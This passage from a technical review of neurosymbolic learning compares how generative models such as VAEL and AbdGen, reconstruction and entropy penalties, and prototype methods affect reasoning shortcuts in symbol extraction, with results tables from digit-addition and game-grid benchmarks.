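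### What the tests of VAEL measured

Misino and colleagues built two data sets. One has 64,400 images of digit pairs, labelled with their sums. The other, called Mario, has 6,720 images that each show two consecutive states of a simple game and are labelled with the move between them. In the game, a figure moves one step up, down, left or right on a three-by-three grid.

The baseline was a modified version of CCVAE, a variational autoencoder that ties part of its code directly to the label, without symbols or a rule in between. The modification was necessary because the original requires a label for each element of the code, and here only the sum was available.

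The evaluation measured generative accuracy as well as label accuracy. The model generates an image together with a label, and a separate classifier identifies the two digits or positions in the image. The result counts as correct if these agree with the label. The digit classifier was right on 97 per cent of single digits, so it should get both digits right about 94 per cent of the time.

| Data set | Model | Reconstruction loss | Label accuracy | Generative accuracy |
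|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit pairs | CCVAE | 1,549 | 52.8% | 51.4% |
| Digit pairs | VAEL | 1,542 | 84.8% | 79.2% |
| Mario | CCVAE | 43,461 | 100% | 0% |
| Mario | VAEL | 42,734 | 97.7% | 81.4% |

CCVAE scored zero on Mario because it reproduced the background and left out the figure, which covers only a small part of the image. This failure is hard to see in the reconstruction losses because most of each loss is a constant. If the Laplace distribution has a scale of 1, each of the 60,000 colour values adds log 2 to the loss whatever the decoder outputs, for a total of 41,589. The remainder is about 1,145 for VAEL and 1,872 for CCVAE. VAEL's generative accuracy on Mario varied between repeated trials, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

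The gap on digit pairs grew when data were scarce. With 10 training images for each pair of digits, or 1,000 in all, VAEL reached a label accuracy of 44.5 per cent and a generative accuracy of 41.5 per cent. Even with ten times as many images, CCVAE reached only 12.1 and 28.4 per cent. If all pairs are equally common, a model that always answers 9 is right 10 per cent of the time, so CCVAE had hardly learned to add. In a simpler version with only the digits 0, 1 and 2, CCVAE needed about 2,500 images per pair to match VAEL's results with 10.

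These results show the effect of the rule more than the effect of generation, because VAEL receives the rules of addition while CCVAE has to infer them from examples. A comparison with a DeepProbLog model that has the same encoder and no decoder would have shown what the generative part contributes, but the paper does not include one.

Misino and colleagues also report no score for how well the predicted digits match the true ones, and generative accuracy does not measure this. If VAEL draws a 3 and a 2 whenever its world is (2, 3), the image still fits the label 5 because the digits have the same sum.

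To test generalisation, they replaced the addition program with programs for multiplication, subtraction and powers, without retraining the networks. On Mario, they had the model draw whole paths to a target, either going up first wherever possible or going right first. The paper gives no scores for these tasks but shows example images, in which the digits satisfy the new operation and the character follows the required path against an unchanged background.

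### Swapped symbols in a generative model

For the digit tasks, success under new rules depended on extra labels. Misino and colleagues explain in an appendix that VAEL might swap (3, 2) and (2, 3), since both pairs add up to 5, and that this would give wrong results for subtraction and powers. They therefore labeled the digits in one image of each pair, 100 of the roughly 42,000 training images, and added a loss term for them. They describe this as merely an agreement between the model and the human about what the symbols mean.

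VAEL could also get multiplication wrong. Its encoder processes both digits together and its decoder draws them together, so the model could swap (1, 4) with (2, 3). Both pairs sum to 5, but their products are 4 and 6. Annotating all hundred pairs also rules out this swap, since 81 would be enough with perfect reconstruction.

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues conjecture that shortcuts might also affect generative models such as VAEL, unless reconstruction happens to prevent them. They reason that shortcuts come from ambiguity in the rule, however a model applies it. The conjecture is easy to prove for at least one permutation of VAEL's symbols.

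In a trained VAEL, we can swap the ten outputs of the small network that represent the left digit with the ten that represent the right, and swap the decoder's matching inputs. The new model outputs the left digit where it should output the right one, but no term of the objective changes. The reconstruction and label terms stay the same, as they do with the penalty, and the divergence stays the same because it depends only on the encoder.

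Random starting weights make neither order more likely, just as they did not make the intended mapping more likely in three-bit parity. Without digit labels, VAEL therefore learns the intended order with probability at most one half.

As long as the free code does not reveal which pair is in the image, the reconstruction term discourages mergings, because the data set contains all hundred pairs.

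VAEL needed no extra labels on Mario, possibly because of the grid. The published layer sizes suggest that the same networks process the two states one at a time, since the decoder takes nine position values rather than eighteen. If the second state lies one square to the right of the first, the label "right" forces the extractor to place it one square to the right of wherever it placed the first. Chaining such moves across the grid shows that a shortcut would have to shift every position by the same amount. On a three-by-three grid, any shift pushes some position off the edge, so only the intended assignment is left. One would therefore expect VAEL's good results on new Mario rules from the labels and shared networks alone, so the results do not show that generative training removes shortcuts.

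### Priors over symbols

VAEL's prior cannot determine which name belongs to which digit, because it applies to the continuous code rather than the symbols, and the small network between them can map a standard Gaussian to any digit frequencies. A prior directly on the symbols can favour the right names, as the earlier example with 0s and 5s showed. A short derivation gives the size of this effect for any permutation of the names.

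Suppose the extractor makes definite assignments, and let p*(g) be how often the true combination g occurs. For an input with true combination g, the part of the divergence that concerns the symbols is then −log p(α(g)). Its average over the data is

D(α) = −Σ p*(g) log p(α(g)), summed over all true combinations g

If the prior gives all K combinations the same probability, every term contains log(1/K), and D(α) equals log K for every α. The divergence is then the same for the intended assignment, a permutation and even a merging. Like the reconstruction penalty, a uniform prior therefore does not favor the intended assignment over a permutation.

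Now suppose the developer knows the true frequencies and uses them as the prior, so that p = p*. The extra cost of a permutation, compared with the intended assignment, is

D(α) − D(intended) = Σ p*(g) log[ p*(g) / p*(α(g)) ]

This is itself a Kullback-Leibler divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if α sends every combination to one that is equally common. The prior thus penalises exactly those permutations that change the frequencies of the symbols.

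In the example of the car that stops for pedestrians and red lights, if 10 per cent of images show a pedestrian and 30 per cent independently show a red light, then a pedestrian without a red light has probability 0.07, and a red light without a pedestrian has probability 0.27. Swapping the two symbols changes the loss only in these two cases, and increases it by 0.27 log(0.27/0.07) + 0.07 log(0.07/0.27) = 0.27 per image on average. If pedestrians and red lights were equally common, the swap would not change the average loss.

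A penalty of 0.27 is enough to decide between two models that are otherwise tied. But it is tiny compared with a reconstruction loss in the hundreds, and a model that has learned the wrong names would have to pass through much worse solutions to correct them. With the weight that Misino and colleagues chose for digits, the penalty would be less than 0.000003.

As a side effect, an informative prior penalises common symbols less than rare ones. If the extractor outputs "red light, no pedestrian" for images that show only a pedestrian, the label stays correct and the divergence falls by 0.07 log(0.27/0.07), or 0.09. However, the decoder can no longer distinguish the two cases, which adds at least 0.17 to the average reconstruction loss, so merging them raises the total loss. If the free code carries the difference and the objective does not penalise information there, the reconstruction loss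 does not rise and merging lowers the total loss.

The prior also has to be right. If a developer believes that pedestrians are more common than red lights when the reverse is true, the swapped names will score better under the objective. Frequencies often differ between places and times of day, so an estimate from one city could be wrong for a model trained on data from another.

Adding a prior to an ordinary predictor has a weaker effect. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, multiply the extractor's probability for each concept vector by a weight w(c), which is smaller the more background rules the vector violates. They then rescale:

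p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) w(c) over all c with rule(c) = y, divided by Σ p(c | x) w(c) over all c

When the extractor puts all its probability on one vector that gives the right label, that vector supplies the only nonzero term in both the numerator and the denominator. Its weight cancels, so the loss is zero whether the vector is the intended one or a shortcut. In a generative model, the prior does not cancel, because the objective includes the probability of the symbols.

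The weights can still guide training while the extractor's predictions are uncertain. Suppose the extractor gives (2, 3) and (3, 2) equal probability, and a background rule that puts the smaller digit first reduces the weight of (3, 2) to 0.135. After rescaling, (2, 3) has a probability of 0.88.

Song and Hoehndorf tested such an ordering rule on a version of MNIST-Addition whose pairs follow a fixed order that the sums do not reveal. Averaged over ten runs, concept F1 was 49.8 with the rule and 26.0 without it, while label accuracy was about 99 per cent either way. When they also used the rule to choose the final symbols, by picking the most probable digits given the predicted sum and the background rules, concept F1 rose to 91.5, and nine of the ten runs scored above 85. Much of the benefit therefore came from correcting the extractor's output rather than from improving the extractor.

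Song and Hoehndorf point out that their ordering rule works because it supplies exactly the information the sums lack. A rule about the parity of the digits made little difference. When they deliberately added a rule that favoured the shortcut, the final symbols moved towards it.

### AbdGen: guessing symbols that fit the rule

Labeling some of the symbols is a more common way to settle their names, and AbdGen tries to get more out of a small number of labels. *Generating by Understanding* (Peng, Zha and colleagues, 2023) bases AbdGen on abduction, which means reasoning backwards from an observation to an explanation for it. Here the observation is that a sequence of images follows a known rule, and the explanation is a set of symbols under which it does.

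AbdGen connects images to symbols through a dictionary that contains a learned vector for each value of a symbol, such as each of the nine positions in the Mario game. An encoder turns an image into a vector of the same kind, and the nearest dictionary entry gives the symbol. The probability of an entry is proportional to exp(−distance), so if there were only two entries, at distances of 0.5 and 2, their probabilities would be 0.82 and 0.18. A second encoder produces the free code, and the decoder draws an image from the free code and the dictionary entry. The decoder receives the entry itself, not the extractor's probabilities, so it cannot use any information contained in them.

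Suppose the rule is that the figure moves right as far as it can and then up. Training on a sequence of three images works as follows.

1. The encoder assigns a position to each image, for example bottom left, top middle and bottom right.
2. A logic program written in Prolog checks the sequence and finds that it breaks the rule, because the figure cannot jump from the bottom left to the top middle.
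3. A separate attention network takes the current positions and the list of violated rules. It proposes other positions, and the logic program checks the proposals one after another.
4. The first proposal that obeys the rule, such as bottom left, bottom middle and bottom right, becomes the training target. If no proposal passes, the program skips the sequence.
5. Training moves the encoder and the dictionary towards the target, while the reconstruction loss trains the decoder to redraw the images.

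The attention network matters because five images, each with nine possible positions, allow 59,049 combinations, and blind guessing would waste most of the checks. Peng and colleagues first train this network and the image model on the labelled data.

Two further losses make the generated image depend on the symbols. The first trains a classifier to predict the symbol from the free code and trains the encoder to make that classifier fail, which removes information about the symbol from the free code. The second replaces the symbol with a random one and uses another network to classify whether the result looks like a real image with that symbol. Peng and colleagues removed each loss in turn in an experiment on photographs of faces, using age group and gender as the symbols. They measured how much the faces generated with new symbols differed from the original photographs. The difference was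 2,901 with both losses, 508 without the first and 515 without the second, so a new symbol changed the face much less when either loss was removed.

AbdGen can also learn a missing rule. It looks for the most probable combination of symbols and rule, given the images and the rules it already has. A candidate rule must account for every sequence that follows the true rule and for none of the counterexamples. Among the candidates that pass, probability is proportional to 1/length², so a rule of three clauses has a weight of 1/9 and a rule of five clauses has a weight of 1/25.

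The counterexamples are necessary because, without them, the simpler rule "move right or up in any order" would also explain every path that goes right first. But the program also assigns symbols to the counterexamples, so it could label the figure as standing still in all of them, which would violate almost any rule of movement. AbdGen prevents this by requiring each image in a counterexample to have the same symbol as the most similar image among the valid sequences.

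AbdGen found the correct rule in 83 per cent of cases on Mario and 97 per cent on faces. MetaAbd, an earlier method that does not use counterexamples, never found it on either data set. On Mario, MetaAbd usually returned a rule that was true but too general.

### How many labels AbdGen needs

Peng and colleagues measured the share of symbols that AbdGen got right with different amounts of labelled data. Besides Mario, they used dSprites, a collection of simple shapes that vary in form, size and orientation.

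| Share of training data with symbol labels | dSprites | Mario |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| 10% | 89.3% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 94.2% | 99.5% |
| 100% | 97.0% | 100% |

With 10 per cent of the labels, AbdGen performed nearly as well as three autoencoders that had all the labels but no logic. The logical rule therefore replaces many labels.

The comparison with VAEL is harder to interpret because the two models received different kinds of labels. Both learned from paths that follow one rule, such as right first and then up, and were tested on moves in the opposite directions. They performed about equally well, although AbdGen had 10 per cent of the labels and VAEL had all of them. But VAEL received the direction of the move between two images and had to infer the positions, while AbdGen received the positions themselves. AbdGen therefore needs fewer labels than VAEL, but each one gives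 more information about the meaning of a symbol and is probably more expensive.

Abduction alone does not rule out shortcuts. The logic program rejects symbols that break the rule, but a permutation of the intended symbols that keeps every sequence valid also passes. Marconato and colleagues point out that abductive learning in general does not guarantee recovering the true concepts. Peng and colleagues report no results without any symbol labels, so it is unclear how often AbdGen would assign the right names without them.

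Searching for rules is also slow because AbdGen builds each candidate from templates called meta-rules, and the search grows quickly with the number of templates. *Pre-Training Meta-Rule Selection Policy for Visual Generative Abductive Learning* (2025) trains a network to select a few templates from a pool of six. The reward is zero if the selected templates cannot produce a valid rule. Otherwise it is 1 for selecting all six and doubles with each template left out. This training takes little compute because it uses symbols without images, and the network tolerated wrong symbols fairly well early in AbdGen's training.

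### Later models

Several later models also generate their inputs, but they differ in whether the decoder depends on the symbols. A model's name does not reliably show whether it generates its inputs. For example, *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) uses diffusion, a technique best known from image generators, to predict the symbols in a given image. It aims to represent dependencies between symbols and does not model how images arise.

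The model most similar to VAEL is a variational autoencoder in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in Discrete-Continuous Domains* (2023), which introduced DeepSeaProbLog, a version of DeepProbLog that also handles continuous quantities. The autoencoder is trained on pairs of digits with their difference and can then generate digits in new contexts without further optimisation. Subtraction removes the ambiguity between left and right that VAEL has with addition, since 3 − 2 and 2 − 3 differ. A model that processes both digits together could still confuse pairs with the same difference, such as (3, 2) and (5, 4).

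VAEL's exact calculation limits it to small problems. A figure with nine possible positions has 9¹⁰ possible paths over ten time steps, or about 3.5 billion, which is far too many to represent as separate worlds. *Relational Neurosymbolic Markov Models* (De Smet, Venturato and colleagues, 2024) breaks the problem into steps, so that the symbols at each step depend only on those at the previous one. At each step, the program follows a sample of possible histories and computes exact probabilities for the next symbols where it can. Combined with a variational autoencoder, this method generated sequences of game images that obey the rules of the game. It makes longer sequences feasible, but it does not resolve ambiguity in the rules.

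*Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) addresses scenes with several objects. An attention mechanism assigns each object its own part of the code, with separate sections for properties such as shape and colour. The method uses labels for as little as 1 per cent of the data to make each section hold the intended property. A logic program then reasons about the resulting symbols.

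*Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (Tamassia, De Smet and Marra, 2026) presents the newest of these models, for agents that learn to predict their surroundings and plan using those predictions. The model compresses what the agent observes into a hidden state, and a small network derives symbols from this state, such as the agent's coordinates. The decoder reconstructs the observation from the hidden state without using the symbols, while the predicted reward depends only on the symbols. To give the agent a new task, the developer writes a new reward function over the same symbols.

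The decoder uses the hidden state, not the symbols, so even perfect reconstruction does not require the symbols to be distinct. Suppose the agent earns a reward only at square (4, 4). A model that outputs (4, 4) there and (0, 0) everywhere else predicts every reward correctly and can still reconstruct every scene. If the developer then moves the goal to (0, 0), the model will predict a reward on every square except the old goal.

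Tamassia and colleagues acknowledge that training on rewards alone may produce such shortcuts, and they compare training with symbol labels for all states, some states and no states. When only some states are labelled, the network may learn to predict a labelled symbol everywhere, so they add a loss term that discourages overconfident predictions.

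## Measured effect on label accuracy and symbol accuracy

VAEL and AbdGen change several things at once, so their scores do not measure the effect of reconstruction alone. Marconato and colleagues (2023) isolated that effect by training the same predictors on MNIST-EvenOdd with and without the reconstruction penalty.

The training set has 6,720 images of digit pairs but covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Another 1,920 images are for validation and 960 for testing. The researchers trained each model ten times, always with a factorised extractor. They chose the learning rate and the penalty weight mainly by label F1 on the validation images.

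| | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label F1 without reconstruction | 85.1 ± 4.6 | 99.3 ± 0.2 | 98.1 ± 0.2 |
| Label F1 with reconstruction | 79.8 ± 1.0 | 99.5 ± 0.2 | 76.3 ± 1.1 |
| Concept F1 without reconstruction | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 0.2 ± 0.1 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Concept F1 with reconstruction | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.1 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The numbers after ± are standard deviations over the ten runs. Reconstruction did not improve symbol accuracy for any of the three predictors, and it lowered label accuracy for two of them. The drop for DeepProbLog is only slightly larger than the standard deviation of its runs without reconstruction. The drop for logic tensor networks is about twenty times the larger of their two standard deviations, so chance cannot explain it.

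### Permuted or merged?

A concept F1 near zero could mean that the models kept all the digits distinct but assigned them the wrong symbols. If a whole-pair decoder reconstructs the 16 training pairs perfectly from the symbols, four assignments are possible in theory. The intended one has a concept F1 of 100, another gets only the odd digits right and scores 50, and the other two score zero. All four use at least nine of the ten symbols, so concept collapse would be 0.1 at most.

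Marconato and colleagues published a confusion matrix for every setting, showing how often the model gave each digit each symbol in the run with the highest label F1. Without reconstruction, DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks used only three symbols. A shared digit network needs at least three to get every sum right, and the only sets of three that work are {3, 5, 7} and {2, 4, 6}. With either set, no digit gets its correct symbol, which explains why the concept scores are near zero.

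The captions describe the matrices of DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks trained with reconstruction as "sub-optimal" shortcuts, meaning wrong symbols that also get some sums wrong. They do not include the number of symbols these models used. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) later reran the remedies with the 2023 code in *Right for the Right Reasons* and also measured concept collapse. With reconstruction alone, collapse was 0.70 for all three predictors, meaning each used three of the ten symbols.

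The trained models had therefore merged digits, so reconstruction did not achieve the one thing it is supposed to guarantee.

This does not contradict Proposition 6, because at least one of its conditions must have failed. Three symbols allow only nine codes, so no decoder can redraw all 16 training pairs from the symbols alone. Either the reconstructions were poor or the decoder got the digits' identity from somewhere else. Both are plausible, because the style variables have plenty of room to leak this information and training may have been too short for good reconstructions. Andolfi and Giunchiglia list ten epochs with batches of 32 for DeepProbLog, or 2,100 updates. Neither study reports reconstruction losses for these models or checks for leakage by swapping codes, so the results are consistent with either explanation.

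In their overview of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues write that reconstruction needs concepts with distinct and separable visual features, and give the digits of MNIST-Addition as an example. EvenOdd uses the same digits, so the images were not the obstacle.

### Why label accuracy fell

Marconato and colleagues found that reconstruction interfered with the training objectives of DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks in all runs. Yet the intended symbol assignment gets every sum right and allows perfect reconstruction, so the loss of label accuracy must arise during training, before a model reaches that assignment.

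One possible reason is that both losses depend on the same code, so a change that lowers one can raise the other. Suppose a model has learned the shortcut with 3, 5 and 7, which maps both 0 and 6 to "3" and maps 4 to "7". Giving 6 its own symbol would lower the reconstruction penalty. But if the model maps 6 to "4", the sum for 0 and 6 becomes 7 instead of 6, and the sum for 4 and 6 becomes 11 instead of 10. Repairing both would require new symbols for the other four even digits. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and most small steps away from the shortcut make the labels worse.

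If competition were the whole explanation, the models should have lost accuracy but used more distinct symbols. In the replication they used three, the same number that DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks used without reconstruction in the original matrices. Competition may still have disturbed training, particularly if the extractor distinguished the digits in its probabilities but not in its most probable symbols. The published scores are not enough to confirm this.

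There is better evidence for incomplete optimisation. Without a decoder, DeepProbLog reached a label F1 of only 85.1. With an entropy penalty instead of reconstruction, its label F1 rose to 98.1 while its concept F1 stayed at 0.1, so it can predict labels much better even with wrong symbols. The original models evidently got stuck before they found a shortcut that fits all the sums.

In the replication, DeepProbLog with reconstruction had a label accuracy of 75 per cent, with a standard deviation that rounds to zero. EvenOdd has eight different pairs, ignoring order. If they are equally common, a model with definite symbols that gets six of the eight right has an accuracy of exactly 75 per cent. For example, it could map 0 and 5 to "1", 3 and 8 to "7", and everything else to "5". It would then get only 2 + 8 and 3 + 7 wrong, with 12 instead of 10 for both. Runs that had stopped too early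 would probably differ more. DeepProbLog also had an accuracy of 75 per cent when the replication used concept labels and no decoder, so it can end up in such a state without reconstruction.

Marconato and colleagues found similar failures on the training set with only three sums (0 + 1, 0 + 2 and 1 + 3), where they did not use reconstruction. The label F1 was 68.1 for DeepProbLog and 67.4 for logic tensor networks. According to the confusion matrices, these models also failed on images of a 3, which appear in only one of the sums.

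The weight of the penalty may have contributed to the drop in accuracy. The researchers gave label F1 priority when choosing the weight, so none of the weights they tried can have avoided the drop, at least on the validation images. But the smallest was 0.1, which may still be far too large if the program sums the penalty over pixels instead of averaging it. Logic tensor networks could be especially sensitive to a large penalty because their label loss is one minus a degree of truth and so never exceeds 1, while DeepProbLog's grows without limit as the probability of the correct sum approaches zero.

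One result suggests that a smaller reconstruction weight protects label accuracy. Label F1 returned to 98.1 when the researchers added both reconstruction and concept labels to logic tensor networks, using a strength of 0.01. The paper does not make clear whether that strength also applied to reconstruction, but the scores are identical to those with concept labels alone, as expected if it did. In that case, the weight was small enough to preserve label accuracy but too small to change the symbols.

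Choosing settings by label F1 may also have hidden some of the potential benefit. This procedure would have rejected a heavier penalty that produced better symbols but worse labels, and the study reports scores only for the chosen settings.

### Why the semantic loss kept its accuracy

The semantic loss has a separate neural layer that predicts the label, and Marconato and colleagues suggest that this is why its label accuracy did not fall. In their implementation, the layer is a network with 50 hidden units that receives the extractor's raw outputs for both digits. It can learn the right sum from these outputs even if the most probable symbols do not add up to it.

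The scores fit this explanation well. Across the eight settings tested, the label F1 of the semantic loss stayed between 99.3 and 99.6, while its concept F1 ranged from 0.1 to 61.5. The confusion matrices also show that its symbols did not always form a valid pair for the label, even without reconstruction. On the three-sum training set, the semantic loss failed on images of a 3 like the other predictors, yet its label F1 was 99.5.

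Reconstruction may therefore have changed the symbols of the semantic loss even though its label score stayed stable. Two tests could check this explanation: adding up the semantic loss's most probable digits and scoring that sum, or giving DeepProbLog a similar label layer. The study did neither, and the semantic loss differs from the other predictors in more than its label layer, so the explanation is likely but unproven.

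### Adding concept labels and entropy

Marconato and colleagues also combined reconstruction with two other remedies. The first was to annotate the digits 4 and 9 wherever they occurred. If the training pairs are equally common, half of the images contain one annotated digit, for a total of 3,360 annotations.

The second was an entropy penalty, equal to one minus the entropy of the average symbol probabilities, with entropy scaled so that ten equally common symbols give 1. A model that uses three symbols equally often has a penalty of 0.52. The intended assignment has a penalty of only 0.02, even though some digits occur in more training pairs than others. The penalty therefore directly discourages merging and does not need a decoder.

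| Added to training | DeepProbLog: labels | DeepProbLog: concepts | Semantic loss: labels | Semantic loss: concepts | Logic tensor networks: labels | Logic tensor networks: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and entropy | 75.4 | 0.2 | 99.6 | 0.1 | 97.9 | 38.1 |
| Reconstruction and concept labels | 84.0 | 1.9 | 99.3 | 61.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
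| Entropy and concept labels | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

Reconstruction helped most when added to concept labels in the semantic loss, raising concept F1 from 21.5 to 61.5. The confusion matrices show that with concept labels alone, the model recognised the annotated 4s and 9s but still had a shortcut, and two correct digits out of ten give a score of about 20. With reconstruction, it failed on only four digits, so reconstruction seems to have helped it find the right symbols for four digits beyond the two annotated ones. The benefit also appeared in the replication, where concept F1 rose from 22 to 46.

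The same combination barely helped the other two predictors. DeepProbLog got even the annotated digits wrong in its best run with concept labels alone. For logic tensor networks, the researchers had to reduce the weight of the concept labels to 0.01 because a larger weight interfered with training. The small weight may explain why these labels had so little effect.

Adding reconstruction to entropy had opposite effects on label F1 for the two predictors without a separate label layer. DeepProbLog's fell from 98.1 to 75.4, and its best run again used three symbols. Logic tensor networks rose from 81.9 to 97.9 on labels but fell from 53.9 to 38.1 on concepts, with a standard deviation of 16.7. Their confusion matrix shows correct predictions for the odd digits and a shortcut for the even ones. This pattern matches one of the four assignments that perfect reconstruction allows, in which 0, 2,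 4, 6 and 8 become 4, 6, 8, 2 and 4. Other assignments would also fit this description, but this result is the closest these models came to the wrong solutions that the theory predicts.

In the replication, adding reconstruction to entropy again lowered DeepProbLog's label F1, from 99 to 85. For logic tensor networks, the changes went the other way, with label F1 falling from 85 to 81 and concept F1 rising from 55 to 61. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviations, so the effect on logic tensor networks is uncertain.

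### What reconstruction adds to the best combination

DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks learned good symbols whenever they were trained with both an entropy term and concept labels. Comparing the results with and without reconstruction shows what reconstruction adds to this combination. The table below gives concept F1 in both studies.

| Predictor | Marconato and colleagues: entropy and labels | With reconstruction | Andolfi and Giunchiglia: entropy and labels | With reconstruction |
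|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 88.0 ± 6.3 | 96.2 ± 0.2 | 96 ± 6 | 98 ± 0 |
| Semantic loss | 41.5 ± 8.2 | 47.2 ± 9.8 | 31 ± 7 | 35 ± 10 |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.6 ± 0.1 | 98.5 ± 0.2 | 98 ± 0 | 95 ± 0 |

Reconstruction mainly made DeepProbLog's results more consistent between runs. Without reconstruction, some runs recovered all ten digits, but the run with the highest label F1 failed on the digit 7. With reconstruction, the ten runs hardly differed, and label F1 rose from 91.9 to 95.4. In the replication, concept F1 improved less and label F1 did not improve, but the variation between runs again almost disappeared.

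The semantic loss gained 4 to 6 points, less than the standard deviation in either study. It did better with only reconstruction and concept labels than with the entropy penalty added, so the penalty seems to have hurt accuracy. Logic tensor networks had almost no room to improve, and in the replication they lost 3 points.

This is expected if entropy and reconstruction have overlapping effects. Both discourage merging symbols, while the labels on 4 and 9 determine the symbols' names. Once the entropy penalty keeps the symbols apart, a decoder adds little, although it may still prevent an occasional bad run.

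A second task can also replace all three remedies. Marconato and colleagues had the models predict the products of the digits as well as their sums on the three-sum training set, and concept F1 rose to at least 98.3 for every predictor. Bortolotti and colleagues found that in the harder case where models also have to learn the rules, even several remedies together often fail to make them learn the intended concepts.

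### Does reconstruction work "only in limited settings"?

In their introduction, Andolfi and Giunchiglia write that reconstruction and entropy penalties work "only in limited settings" and fail on harder problems. They refer to the tasks in rsbench, a collection of tests for reasoning shortcuts from *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024).

They tested reconstruction only on EvenOdd, although they also tested their own method on a puzzle with coloured shapes and on driving scenes. Their results support the claim that reconstruction by itself fails on EvenOdd, where concept F1 was 7 for DeepProbLog, 1 for the semantic loss and 5 for logic tensor networks. It may well fail on other tasks too, but they did not test this.

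Low concept scores are also weak evidence against a method that receives no symbol labels. No such method can reliably find the right names on EvenOdd, as the example of the two countries with different digit names showed. The concept collapse of 0.70 is the more serious failure, because reconstruction could have prevented it without symbol labels.

The replication is less useful for measuring the loss of label accuracy because Andolfi and Giunchiglia ran the remedies themselves but took the scores without remedies from rsbench.

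| Label F1 | 2023 study: no remedy | 2023 study: reconstruction | Replication: no remedy | Replication: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 79.8 | 94 | 74 |
| Semantic loss | 99.3 | 99.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Logic tensor networks | 98.1 | 76.3 | 66 | 71 |

Scores with reconstruction are similar in the two studies, but scores without it differ. As a result, adding reconstruction to logic tensor networks appears to lower accuracy by 22 points in one comparison and raise it by 5 in the other. The 2023 comparison is the better guide because the same researchers tested the networks with and without reconstruction. Still, the same predictor scored 98.1 in one study and 66 in the other without any remedy, which shows how strongly label accuracy depends on training details.

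The label scores measure performance on combinations that appeared in training, although Andolfi and Giunchiglia describe the test pairs as unfamiliar to the model. A model with a concept F1 of 1 could not reach a label F1 of 99 on new combinations, because its wrong symbols fit only the sums it was trained on.

### One labelled image per digit

Andolfi and Giunchiglia propose using prototypes instead of a decoder. A network turns each image into a vector of 64 numbers, and the prototype for a digit is the average vector of its labelled images. The probability that a new image shows a given digit is proportional to exp(−d), where d is the squared distance to that digit's prototype. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for "3" and 3 to the one for "8", and no other digit is close, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the network so that it classifies the labelled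 images correctly and obeys the rule on the images that have only a sum.

With one labelled image of each digit as a prototype, concept F1 was 96 for DeepProbLog, 98 for the semantic loss and 95 for logic tensor networks, and concept collapse was zero for all three. The researchers write that the older remedies matched these F1 scores for DeepProbLog and logic tensor networks only when entropy, concept labels and reconstruction were combined, but in their table the scores were 96 and 98 without reconstruction. Prototypes need ten annotations instead of thousands, and they also work with the semantic loss, for which no combination of the older remedies exceeded 46 in the replication.

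Part of the prototypes' success comes from the labels. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained ordinary extractors on altered copies of the same ten images, concept F1 reached 55 for DeepProbLog, 42 for the semantic loss and 39 for logic tensor networks. When they repeated the pretraining before every epoch, F1 was 94 for the semantic loss but only 19 for logic tensor networks. Prototypes were therefore more dependable than pretraining, but a fair comparison with reconstruction would give the decoder the same ten labels, which none of these studies did.

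Prototypes seemed to reduce label F1, which was 98 for DeepProbLog but only 74 for the semantic loss and 71 for logic tensor networks. Andolfi and Giunchiglia attribute the two lower scores to training objectives that tolerate occasional wrong labels. F1 probably exaggerates the problem, because label accuracy was 97 and 91 per cent respectively. F1 gives every sum equal weight, and EvenOdd has only three correct sums. If the model scores 98 on each but sometimes predicts a fourth sum that never occurs, that sum scores zero and the average drops to about 74.

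*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) kept the prototypes but replaced the loss that enforces the rule. Its method lists the digit pairs with the correct sum, uses the prototypes to compare them with the images, and trains the network towards the pairs that match best. On EvenOdd it identified 96 per cent of the digits correctly. An earlier method that also searched among valid pairs, but had no labelled images, identified 27 per cent. Training took up to half as long per epoch as with the prototypes of Andolfi and Giunchiglia.

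Neither prototype method needs a decoder. If a developer can label one image of each digit, the prototype methods are more promising on this task than the reconstruction penalty, which left the digits merged when used alone.

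## Reconstruction of complex scenes

Handwritten digits suit reconstruction unusually well. Each digit fills most of its image, the background is black, and merging two digits that differ in 100 of 784 pixels affects 13 per cent of the picture. In a photograph of a street, the objects that determine the answer can be tiny, and most of the picture shows things that appear in none of the rules.

### Why small objects hardly count

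A pixel loss adds up errors over the whole image, so an object's effect on it depends on the object's area and contrast, regardless of its importance. Suppose the loss is the mean squared error on pixel values from 0 to 1, and a distant pedestrian covers 0.5 per cent of a frame while the sky covers 30 per cent. If the decoder paints road in place of the pedestrian, each of those pixels might be off by 0.3, which adds 0.005 × 0.3² = 0.00045 to the loss. If the error in the sky falls from 0.05 to 0.03, the loss falls by 0.30 × (0.05² − 0.03²) = 0.00048. A barely noticeable improvement to the sky therefore lowers the loss slightly more than drawing the pedestrian does.

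Rare objects affect the average reconstruction error even less. If one frame in ten contains this pedestrian, the frames are otherwise alike, and the code does not record whether the pedestrian is present, the formula for merged images gives an average error of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.00045, or about 0.00004. The better sky reduces the error in every frame, and its average effect is twelve times as large.

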